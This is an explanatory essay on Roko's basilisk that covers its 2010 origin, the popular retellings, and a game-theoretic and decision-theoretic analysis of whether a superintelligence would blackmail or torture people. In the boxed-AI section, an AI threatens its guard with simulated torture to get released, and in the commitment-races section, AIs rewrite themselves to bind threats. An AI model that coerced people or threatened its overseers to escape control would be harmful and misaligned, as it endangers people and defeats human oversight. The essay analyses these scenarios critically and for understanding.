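# Would a superintelligence run torture simulations? Motives, costs and limits on self-improvement

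## The scenario and the claims it depends on

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. A user called Roko published the argument on the web forum LessWrong in July 2010. The argument is also named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because by Roko's reasoning hearing the argument puts a person in more danger. In most tellings the punishment is a torture simulation, a computation that the AI runs so that a simulated mind in it suffers. The basilisk is the best-known scenario involving such simulations, though an AI might conceivably run them for reasons other than punishment.

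A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, because it can do nothing else, but a system that also outdid the best physicists and negotiators at their own work might. A simulation is a computation that follows the behaviour of some other system, as a weather model follows the air. An emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. For someone who plays the piano for the love of it, playing is a final goal, and the reason to buy sheet music is instrumental. In Roko's story, the AI punishes people because it wants people in 2010 to have behaved differently, so its reason is instrumental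 and does not depend on wanting anyone to suffer for its own sake.

### What Roko argued

Roko wrote the post for a small circle of readers. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that hoped a superintelligence with good values would be built before one without them. Many of the forum's readers gave the institute money or felt that they should. Roko titled his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had described the burden in a post the day before. An altruist who thinks the institute's work is the most important thing in the world wants to give it everything, and has to do so without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

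Roko supposed that all goes well and the result is a well-meaning singleton, a single agent with no rival able to check it. More than 150,000 people die each day before it exists, according to RationalWiki's hostile but detailed article *Roko's basilisk*, so the singleton would prefer to have arrived sooner. More money for work on existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) would make a good arrival more likely. The singleton may therefore have committed itself to punish everyone who knew of those risks and gave less than all of their disposable income. A commitment here is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a threat or promise even when it would then prefer not to. Donors who foresaw the punishment would give more. The singleton cannot send a message back to them, so the threat has to work through their own prediction of it. The forum's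 users called this kind of threat acausal blackmail.

Roko noted that the resulting distribution of rewards is odd. People who ignore existential risk get a world of plenty, because a threat cannot influence someone who never thinks about it. The singleton's supporters fare worse, and for perhaps "the least generous half" of them the new world is "a living hell". People who have thought about the argument are in the most danger, because they can better predict the AI and so respond to its threat. Roko called this unjust, and also "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent which only adds up benefits and harms could accept tormenting some people if that saved many more lives. According to RationalWiki's article, he imagined the AI simulating people to predict their behaviour and then punishing the simulations for it.

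The "trick" in the title was a way to meet the singleton's demand. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to give away any winnings, therefore wins in some branch and donates the money there. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

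His larger target was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a well-meaning superintelligence should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second wish his volition. The proposal applies the same idea to humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it acts on the wishes that converge.

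Roko thought that an AI of this design might torture its donors if it also reasoned acausally. Yudkowsky's essay gives some grounds for doubt. In another of its examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of a hatred he would disown on reflection, so the extrapolation leaves out the killing. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to do it, though he called that rule provisional, and he wanted the system to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes rejected it. He later put the probability that such an AI would torture people for not helping at about zero. That estimate is a judgement about human nature, not a proof, because nobody has worked out how to compute an extrapolated volition. Still, Roko's view depends on the more surprising premise that people who had become kinder by their own standards would agree to torment their benefactors.

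Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, but most retellings get this backwards. When one commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob to storm the institute's gates and would not bring in donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted a different goal for the AI, one that ruled out punishing people who worked to reduce the risks. Rob Bensinger reproduces the exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) and describes the confusion in terms of logic. Roko asserted that if we build this AI, it will punish us. Someone who accepts that conditional can conclude that the punishment will happen, or can find the punishment unacceptable and reject the plan to build the AI. Roko rejected the plan, but his critics reported him as concluding that the punishment would happen.

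### The popular version and its reception

The version that spread is simpler and assumes more. In Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in a passage that Internet of Bugs quotes in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, the AI promises not to make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it for "billions of subjective years" if you work to create the AI as fast as possible. Subjective years are years as the copy experiences them, and a fast enough computer could fit many of them into a short stretch of ordinary time. Other versions go further. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar, in whose account the torture is eternal. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, the punishment extends to people who are long dead. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026)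 describes an omnipotent AI that goes after anyone who foresaw it and either opposed it or declined to help, so it is prudent to start building it.

In this form the argument resembles Pascal's wager, which weighs the small sacrifice of believing in God against an infinite punishment for unbelief. The anthropologist Beth Singler examines how the argument draws on religious ones in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The retelling also changes what the AI must be able to do. In Roko's central passage, the threatened donors might still be alive when the singleton arrives. Chivers's AI has to reconstruct a mind, and the Review-Journal's has to reconstruct one whose brain has long decayed.

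Much of the argument's fame comes from Yudkowsky's reaction to it. He called Roko an idiot, wrote in capitals that thinking in detail about superintelligences blackmailing people is the only thing that could give them a motive to do it, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for several years. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that the forum's users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later explained, in a comment reprinted in LessWrong's wiki entry on the affair, that he thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared that somebody might repair it, and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. There is little evidence that many users believed the argument. Commenters rejected it at the time, although Roko reported that one person at the institute had already had nightmares about the idea. Of the 1,469 readers of the forum and its offshoots who answered a 2016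 survey question about whether the argument was correct, 75 (about 5 percent) said yes, and eight of those also said that they did not know what the argument was. Another 339 called it correct but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures are rough, but they do not suggest that belief in the argument was widespread. In a criticism that circulated in 2026, Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs grants that some people who fear AI disown every version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers they ascribe to superintelligence. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) discusses the passage and compares the AI to a vengeful God who casts people into hell. This complaint is fair against the popular version, but it has less force against forecasts of AI disaster in general,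 since an AI could do enormous harm without being able to resurrect anybody.

### Five claims

The popular version holds together only if all of the following are true.

1. A superintelligence comes to exist, and its powers are vast.
2. It can rebuild particular people, closely enough that the result thinks as they did and can suffer.
3. It can afford the computation, in chips and in energy, given everything else it could do with them.
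4. It has a reason to make those people suffer, either because it wants suffering for its own sake or because the suffering serves some other goal.
5. It still has that reason when the time comes, after it already exists and after the people in question have helped or failed to help.

The scenario requires all five claims to be true, so its probability is that of the first claim multiplied by that of each later claim given the ones before it. Some months after the post, Roko wrote that the chance of harm from these ideas was small but not very small, "more like 1/500". Five probabilities of about 29 percent each would multiply to that figure. Someone who gives any one claim a probability of one in a thousand must think the whole scenario less likely than Roko did, whatever they think of the other four.

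Some of the claims support one another. An AI that can reconstruct the dead probably has computing power to spare, so assuming it has vast powers also makes it easier to believe it could spare enough to run the simulations. The same assumption doesn't support the claims about motive, because greater capability lets an agent do more of what it has reason to do, and waste more, without giving it a reason to torture anyone.

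It is unclear how powerful an AI the first claim requires. Brown complains that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe superintelligence both as exceeding every human at almost every mental task and as being smarter than humanity collectively. He is right that these differ, because an AI could outdo each living person and still fall well short of what billions of people achieve together over decades. The weaker kind might be enough for a threat against living people, while rebuilding dead people from whatever traces they left seems more likely to require the stronger kind.

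The claim about motive also assumes that you would regard a simulated copy as yourself. RationalWiki's article points out that if you don't, the copy's torture does not threaten you, and the AI gains nothing by threatening it. West Coast Stat Views more bluntly asks why anyone should be terrified that a character in a computer simulation might be based on them. This objection weakens the threat, but a conscious copy would still suffer whether or not it was you.

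Weaker versions of the scenario can omit some of the claims. If the victims are still alive when the AI arrives, as Roko's donors might have been, it doesn't have to recreate them or use much computing power to hurt them. These versions still depend on the same claims about motive.

Another version concerns a boxed AI, which its makers keep on an isolated computer. A commenter on Bensinger's essay describes the AI telling its guard that unless he lets it out, it will create billions of simulations of him and torture them, and that he may already be one of the simulations. RationalWiki's article traces the idea to a February 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, some months before Roko's. This AI does not yet have power over the world, and it does not need to influence the past, because the guard hears the threat before he decides. The threat is therefore ordinary blackmail. The AI may not even need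 to be able to copy the guard, if he is frightened enough to believe it. The commenter had heard of at least one role-playing experiment in which a similar argument got the "AI" released, though this is hearsay, if believable.

Other versions of the scenario don't involve simulating a particular person. In a passage that Brown quotes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study how they react to various stimuli. Such minds could suffer even if nobody wanted to punish them, and they need not resemble anyone who ever lived. This version still depends on how much computing the simulations would take, whether simulated minds can feel, and whether the AI has a motive, which could be as ordinary as curiosity or planning.

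Lastly, an AI whose final goal was suffering itself would have a reason to torture people even if doing so influenced no one, so that reason would remain after people had made their choices. This version of the scenario requires an explanation of how an AI would come to have such a goal. The goal of Roko's singleton is easier to explain, since it only wants to save lives, but by the time it can punish anyone, it can no longer change what people donated in 2010.

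## Why carrying out a threat gains nothing after the fact

When Roko published his argument, commenters on LessWrong objected that an AI that already existed would only waste resources by torturing people for past decisions. A two-move game makes the objection precise. A person first chooses whether to help build the AI. The AI then comes to exist, sees what the person did, and either punishes them, losing c units, or does nothing and loses none. Suppose the person loses 1 unit by helping and 100 if punished, while the AI gains 10 from the help and c is 1.

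| The person | The AI | Person's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | does nothing | −1 | 10 |
| helps | punishes | −101 | 9 |
| does not help | does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| does not help | punishes | −100 | −1 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. If the person helped, the AI gets 10 by doing nothing and 9 by punishing. If the person didn't help, it gets 0 by doing nothing and −1 by punishing. Either way, punishing leaves the AI worse off by c. A person who can work this out expects no punishment, so helping would lower their payoff by 1 and gain them nothing. The numbers are arbitrary, but doing nothing is the AI's better last move for any c above zero. Worse torture doesn't change this, because the AI compares only its own payoffs.

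The AI would do better if it could bind itself in advance to carry out its threat. If it was certain to punish everyone who didn't help, and nobody else, the person would help, because −1 is better than −100. The AI would then gain 10 because the person believed the threat, and it wouldn't lose c because it wouldn't have to carry the threat out.

This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, the view that a rational agent weighs only what its act would cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it the academic standard, although they think it goes wrong when other agents can predict one's choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the rule as choosing the action a that gives the highest value of

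$$\sum_e P(e \mid do(a))\,u(e), \quad \text{where} \quad P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

Here e is an outcome, u(e) is its value to the agent, and s is some fact hidden from the agent. The important term is P(s), the probability of s, which stays the same whatever action the agent considers. Suppose an AI has lost all records of 2010 and thinks it 30 percent likely that a certain person helped. If that help is worth 10 units, the AI expects 3 units if it does nothing and 2 if it punishes the person. Punishing can't raise the 30 percent. Logical decision theories, on which an agent also weighs how others' predictions depend on its way of deciding, might give another answer.

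### Why people carry out threats anyway

People and governments do sometimes carry out threats at great cost to themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). He uses "threat" for a declaration that you will do something you would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. If you tell a companion to close the window or you will blow up both of you, he knows you won't do it unless you have somehow left yourself no choice. Kamiński (2017) describes how Reinhard Selten later turned this idea into a formal test, subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be the best one from every point the game could reach. The strategy "punish whoever didn't help" fails this test in the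 game above.

One way to make a threat credible is to commit to it. Schelling's examples include signing a contract with a third party, handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, and driving too fast to stop. These commitments work only if the other side can see them before it chooses. Schelling adds that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, because then there is "neither incentive nor commitment for retaliation". People who declined to donate in 2010 had done that. In a related setting, where a predictor rewards an agent according to what it expects the agent to do, Everitt and colleagues find that a causal agent signs a binding contract only if it can do so before the prediction. An AI switched on in 2040 could immediately rewrite itself to punish without exception, but that would not change what people donated in 2010.

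Philosophers have debated, mostly with nuclear war in mind, whether committing to a punishment can make it rational to carry out. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes a leader who wants above all to minimise harm, and who can reduce the risk of an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating only kills more people. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating would still be rational, because forming the intention had been. By 1994 he held instead that acting on an intention is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never formed the intention. Keeping a promise can meet that condition if the promise brought you something in return, but carrying out a failed threat cannot.

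Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes being disposed to do something from actually doing it. On a desert island, a bully with a bomb hopes to enslave you with threats. You might sensibly train yourself to ignore all threats, if the bully can see that you have done so. But if he then mistakenly threatens to blow you both up over a coconut, it would be irrational to ignore him and die. *Devil's Bargains*, by David Lewis, argues similarly that with nuclear weapons it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Lewis credits the view to Gregory Kavka, whose *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* describes a nation that can deter its rival only by really intending to retaliate.

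None of these positions gives Roko's AI much reason to punish. Even Gauthier's 1984 view, the most favorable to punishment, requires an intention that was worth forming because of its effect on others, but this AI can form its intention only after the donors have chosen. MacIntosh proposes that an agent in the leader's position should change its aims so that it wants to carry out the threat. An AI that did this would punish willingly, but it would have no more reason beforehand to change its aims than to punish.

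The AI's makers are better placed to threaten people, because they are alive before the AI is built, when help is still useful. They could build an AI that punishes non-helpers and tell everyone about it, which would be an ordinary threat that requires no unusual decision theory. But they have little reason to, because they can pay for help, whereas a threat of torture gives everyone who hears it a reason to stop the project, as the commenter who brought up a mob in reply to Roko pointed out. The makers also face the last-move problem themselves. Once the AI works, they would prefer to delete the instruction, and outsiders will expect them to unless they have given up the ability to change their own superintelligence, which would be reckless for the sake of some extra donations.

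### Reputation

A threatener may also accept a loss to punish one person because others are watching. Schelling notes that the threatener then gains by making its future threats more credible. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, tests this idea with a story about a chain store with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs. A competitor that stays out gets 1, and the store gets 5. If the competitor enters, they each get 2 when the store cooperates and nothing when it starts a price war.

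In the twentieth town the store has no later competitor to deter, so it cooperates, and the competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't scare off the twentieth competitor, so the store cooperates there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40, but a store that fought the first three and scared off the other 17 would earn 85. Selten did not expect well-informed people to behave as this backward reasoning predicts.

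Rosenthal's explanation is that nobody is certain what another person will do next. He asked people to imagine a sensible stranger choosing between an outcome that gives the stranger a dollar and them a million, and one that gives both of them nothing. Most would accept a guaranteed sum below a million to avoid relying on the stranger. In the chain-store game, a competitor that thinks the store will cooperate with probability q expects 2q from entering, so it stays out if q is below one half. Rosenthal argues that even small doubts about the last towns can grow as players reason backwards to earlier ones, until most competitors stay out.

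An AI that has outlasted all resistance is in the same situation as in the twentieth town. Roko's singleton has no rivals, and if it doesn't need anyone's cooperation, it gains nothing from a reputation for cruelty. An AI that still wants to influence somebody is in the situation of an earlier town, but its audience has to see the punishment. Nobody would see a simulation running on the AI's own computers unless the AI showed it to them, and an AI able to rebuild a mind could presumably fake the recording with less computation. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2014 comment that LessWrong reprints, saying that a blackmailing AI would much rather have you believe the threat than use any resources to carry it out.

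Doubt of Rosenthal's kind can still frighten the victim. With the payoffs in the table, a person should help if refusing raises the chance of punishment by more than one percentage point. If the torture is a million times worse, an increase of one in 100 million is enough. Any chance of an AI that torments its own builders counts against helping, because it reduces the difference in risk between refusing and helping. The AI's last move stays the same, because the victim's fear gives it no reason to punish.

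### Anger

Emotions can make people carry out threats when calculation would not. *Credible Threats* (2025) points out that earlier work on deterrence assumed that people could commit to their threats, and explains credibility through anger and frustration. The economist Robert Frank had argued that emotions evolved partly to stop people going back on threats and promises. *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (Ross and Dumouchel, 2004) criticises the game theory in his argument.

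There is good experimental evidence that some people punish even when it can't deter anyone. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, had 111 young men in Zurich play a game in which two players could entrust money to a third, who chose how much to return. The men could then pay to reduce the third player's earnings. In some rounds he would never learn he had been punished, so the punishment couldn't teach him anything. The men still punished him more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share, and more when he had made the choice himself than when a computer had made it for him. They spent more when he would find out, which suggests that they also wanted to deter.

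A larger study found less desire for revenge. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six one-off games in which another player could steal 20 pence from them. Victims could usually pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the thief's money. About 43 percent never punished anybody, and 72 percent of those said they would have done so if it had been free. Only 11 people followed the pattern the researchers had defined as revenge, although about two in five fitted none of the defined patterns exactly.

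For an agent that values retribution at v, the payoff from punishing is v − c instead of −c, so even a mild taste for revenge is enough to motivate punishment when c is small. *When Punishment Pays* explains the human taste for revenge as a disposition that evolved because it benefits the punisher on average over repeated encounters, and that persists in one-off games where it doesn't. An AI has no such evolutionary history, though it might pick up vindictiveness from human writing, or from the original brain if it began as an emulation. That would depend on the particular AI, because the game itself doesn't create a taste for revenge.

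### Punishing people who can still resist

The causal argument is much weaker when the AI wants to change what living people will do next. Suppose punishing one opponent still loses the AI 1 unit of value, each additional person who cooperates gains it 10, and 1,000 people are watching. Punishment then breaks even if it makes each of them 0.01 percentage points more likely to cooperate. An AI that was powerful but not yet secure could therefore have an ordinary reason to hurt people.

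But that reason favours punishing current resistance, not past failure to help. Nobody can go back and help in 2010, and nearly everyone alive would be guilty of not having done so. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying leaves them better off, so those already condemned may as well fight. The AI would do better to pardon past inaction and punish new resistance, and it could do that with prisons, which need no simulated minds. Prisons would not be enough against someone who would rather die than obey. Such a person would no longer see death as an escape if the AI could convince them that it would rebuild and torture them.

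Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* offers a more political version. It predicts that governments will run the first superintelligent machines, and notes that governments make their own laws and that even the best have tortured when they thought their survival was at stake. A lawless superintelligence at the head of a state, competing with others, would wish it had existed sooner, and could promise to punish anyone who had foreseen it and not helped. The essay adds that dictatorships treat people who tried to prevent them badly, and calls the scenario "unlikely but terrifying".

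A new dictatorship has practical reasons to punish its old opponents, since people who fought it last year may well fight it again, and punishing them warns others. The same reasons apply to people who campaigned against the AI and might obstruct it now. They don't apply to the dead, or to the many people who heard about the AI and did nothing. Punishing either group would not have brought the AI into existence any sooner.

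The case for punishment is strongest if the government makes the threat itself, before the AI exists. It could announce that its future AI will punish foreigners and exiles who refuse to help, build the instruction in so that no later official can remove it, and let outsiders check the code. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds, and this design would prevent that. The AI would torture people because it was built to, whether or not it gained anything. But everyone the government had threatened would then know who was behind the project and could try to stop it before it was finished.

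## Whether a future AI could blackmail people who predict it

Roko thought an AI switched on in 2040 might influence people in 2010, even though it could not cause anything to happen then, because they could predict its behaviour and act on the prediction. He borrowed the idea from decision theories designed for agents that predict one another. The standard test case for these theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

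### Newcomb's problem and the copy

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares describe the problem as a choice about two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B only if she expected you to take only box B. She has left, and the contents of the boxes won't change.

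Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because you get $1,000 more that way whatever box B holds. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so people who accept it usually find box B empty. On average they get 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, while people who take only box B average $990,000. With these prizes, taking only box B does better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

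Defenders of taking both boxes answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Philosophers still disagree, but Roko's argument requires only that a superintelligence might agree with Yudkowsky and Soares.

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue when you play it against a copy of yourself. You and the copy sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, since that brings an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so both leave with $1,000. An agent who realises that the copy will make the same choice cooperates and leaves with $1,000,000.

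### Logical decision theories

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* treats a decision-maker as a computation that may be running in more than one place. His agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. In his 2009 summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he writes that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out.

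Functional decision theory is a later version of the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one of them working properly and giving a different answer. A good predictor's model of you is related to your decision in much the same way. An agent with decision procedure D, on observing x, therefore picks the action a with the highest value of

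$$\sum_e P(e \mid do(D(x)=a))\,u(e).$$

The causal rule uses do(a) instead of do(D(x) = a), so the probability of any fact already settled is the same for every action the agent considers. With do(D(x) = a), that probability can change if the fact is somebody's prediction of D. The agent thinks that if its procedure led to taking both boxes, the predictor would have worked that out, without any signal travelling back in time.

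In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2009) asked what source code an AI should have, and arrived at what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai's AI treats the world as a program that runs the AI's own code somewhere inside it. For each input, the AI picks the output with the best overall results across all the worlds it cares about, including worlds it now knows it isn't in.

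Dai's example is called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. If you start with $100 and would pay, you end with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. If you would refuse, you end with $100 either way. Dai's AI pays after seeing heads, even though it knows it will get nothing back. Roko's argument depends on an AI of this kind, because an AI that pays when it can no longer benefit might also punish people for choices they have already made.

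### Alice and Bob

A simple case shows how the blackmail is supposed to work. Alice lives now, and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Alice is certain that Bob will exist and has a complete copy of his source code. Bob wants her to leave him a large sum of money.

1. Before deciding, Alice works through Bob's code to see what he will do if she leaves the money and what he will do if she doesn't.
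2. If Bob follows causal decision theory, she finds that he won't spend anything on punishing her, because by then she has either left the money or kept it. She keeps it.
3. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he reasons that Alice has in effect been running his decision procedure in her head. If the procedure leads to mercy, she foresaw mercy and kept the money. If it leads to punishment, she foresaw punishment and paid.
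4. Bob prefers to be paid, so his procedure settles on punishing Alice if she keeps the money.
5. Alice sees this in the code and pays, and Bob has no need to punish her.

With the payoffs of the earlier two-move game, Bob gets 10 by being a punisher and nothing by being merciful. He tortures somebody only if the blackmail fails.

Alice has to model Bob accurately enough to tell whether he will really punish her or only wants her to think he will. She also has to give in.

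### When real punishment beats a bluff

The first two conditions determine whether it is worth the AI's while to punish anyone. Let h<sub>r</sub> be the probability that a person helps if the AI really will punish those who don't, and h<sub>b</sub> the probability that they help if the AI is bluffing. Let v be the value of the help and c the cost of punishing one person. Real punishment pays only if

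$$(h_r - h_b)\,v > (1 - h_r)\,c.$$

The left side is the value of the extra help the AI gets by making a real threat instead of bluffing. The right side is the loss it expects from having to punish everyone who doesn't help. With v = 10 and c = 1, the outcome depends on how many people would have fallen for a bluff.

| Help if the AI really punishes | Help if it bluffs | Value of extra help, per person | Expected cost, per person | Does punishing pay? |
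|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.7 | yes |
| 30% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | no |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.7 | no |

People wouldn't have to be very good at telling the two apart. Suppose they help only if they judge the threat to be real, and they judge either kind of AI correctly with probability q. With the same payoffs, punishing is worthwhile for the AI once q exceeds about 52.4 percent. If the resources used for torture are worth, say, a millionth as much as the help, a gap of one in a million between h<sub>r</sub> and h<sub>b</sub> is enough. That people predict AIs badly is therefore a weak objection. But if the gap is exactly zero, punishing is never worthwhile, however few resources it takes.

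The gap is probably zero, or so close to it that a superintelligence would treat it as zero. Nobody in 2010 had the code of an AI that didn't exist yet. Roko's readers saw the same post, and would have been equally frightened by it, whether the eventual AI turned out to be a punisher or a bluffer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. A logical agent doesn't reward or punish people whose behaviour doesn't depend on its own. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the agent defects, because the rock would have cooperated anyway.

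Even having an AI's code might not be enough to tell whether it will keep its word. Imagine that you hold a captive AI, and it promises you half the universe if you let it out. You inspect its code, understand most of it, and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50 percent. That gives you an expected quarter of the universe, so you release it. But you would also have released a liar that looked the same to you, and the liar would keep the whole universe. Threats have the same weakness, because an AI that wants people to believe it will punish them has good reason to hide any part of its mind that would decide not to.

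However, the victim may not need to understand the whole AI. *The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains acausal trade (bargaining without any contact) through two players who each have a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Critch (2023) argues in *Acausal normalcy* that simulation is an inefficient way to trade like this. Each side can instead write a proof about the other, which can be short, whereas simulations of simulations would never end. A reader who reviewed the post in the comments is unconvinced, because searching for such proofs is intractable and the known results cover only toy cases.

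A LessWrong post from April 2026, which readers voted down, makes a similar point about the basilisk. It argues that most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it tortures people, so a human has to follow only the short piece of reasoning that does. The post adds that the AI could use fewer resources by torturing people in only a few randomly chosen worlds.

This is a fair answer to anyone who says that only a superintelligence could predict a superintelligence. But the short piece of reasoning is roughly "punishing would have won me help, so I will punish", and a person can just as easily imagine a bluffer thinking that. The author replies that if an AI runs through the reasoning and then ignores it, the human was mistaken to find the reasoning sound. That may be true, but people who make this mistake help a bluffer as readily as a punisher, so h<sub>r</sub> equals h<sub>b</sub>.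 The author also cites the many people the idea disturbs. Their distress is real, but they feel it without knowing anything about the particular AI that will exist.

### Refusing to give in

A victim who could read the AI's code could still defeat the blackmail by being someone who doesn't pay. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She has a program that will publish the secret unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid. An agent that follows causal decision theory pays when it gets the demand, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and that makes it a good target. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse even after getting the demand, so the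 blackmailer never starts the program.

Functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demand. If her error rate rises above 0.1 percent, refusing costs more than paying, so the functional agent pays. The break-even rate is the demand divided by the damage. So if the torture is a billion times worse than the demand, a functional agent defies the basilisk only if it thinks that refusing carries less than a one-in-a-billion chance of torture.

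Yudkowsky has proposed a subtler policy for bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. Under Yudkowsky's policy, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes it, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for a fair split. If the proposer demands $9, you accept with a probability just under 5/9, and the proposer's average is again just below $5. Against the $6 demand, you average about $3.33 instead of the $4 you would get by always accepting, but you give proposers no reason to ask for more than half.

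Rejecting every unfair offer would be simpler, but then two honest people who disagreed by a cent about what was fair could never make a deal. A blackmailer, by contrast, brings nothing to share. If her fair share is zero, the probability of giving in under the rule is also zero. The rule is still only a proposal, and *ultimatum game*, a reference entry that describes it, notes that nobody has derived a solution to the game from any plausible decision theory.

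No one has proved that a logical decision theory is immune to blackmail, either. When Yudkowsky answered Roko in 2010, he thought it obvious that agents should accept mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, but he admitted he couldn't yet prove it formally. In 2017, he and Soares still had no general method for working out which facts depend on an agent's decision procedure, and no formal definition of the "fair" problems on which they expected their theory to do best.

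If the AI can predict each person separately, it has a good reason to leave refusers alone, because torturing someone who would never have given in gains it nothing from that person. But if refusers are safe, more people will want to become refusers, and the AI would want to have prevented this by committing in advance to punish them too. Both the AI and the people it threatens would then want to commit first.

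### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to make binding commitments. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat. In a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, both die.

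An agent who learns of another's commitment before making their own has moved second, even if they lived decades earlier. An AI in 2040 might therefore move before a person in 2010, if that person pictures the AI as already bound to punish them and only then decides what to do. This makes Yudkowsky's furious order not to think about blackmailers in detail easier to understand.

Kokotajlo expects some of these races to end badly. In his example, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies harshly. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, so when they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that victims may find it harder to hit back. He isn't certain that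 the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a promising solution, to avoid simulating the other side until you have committed, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days.

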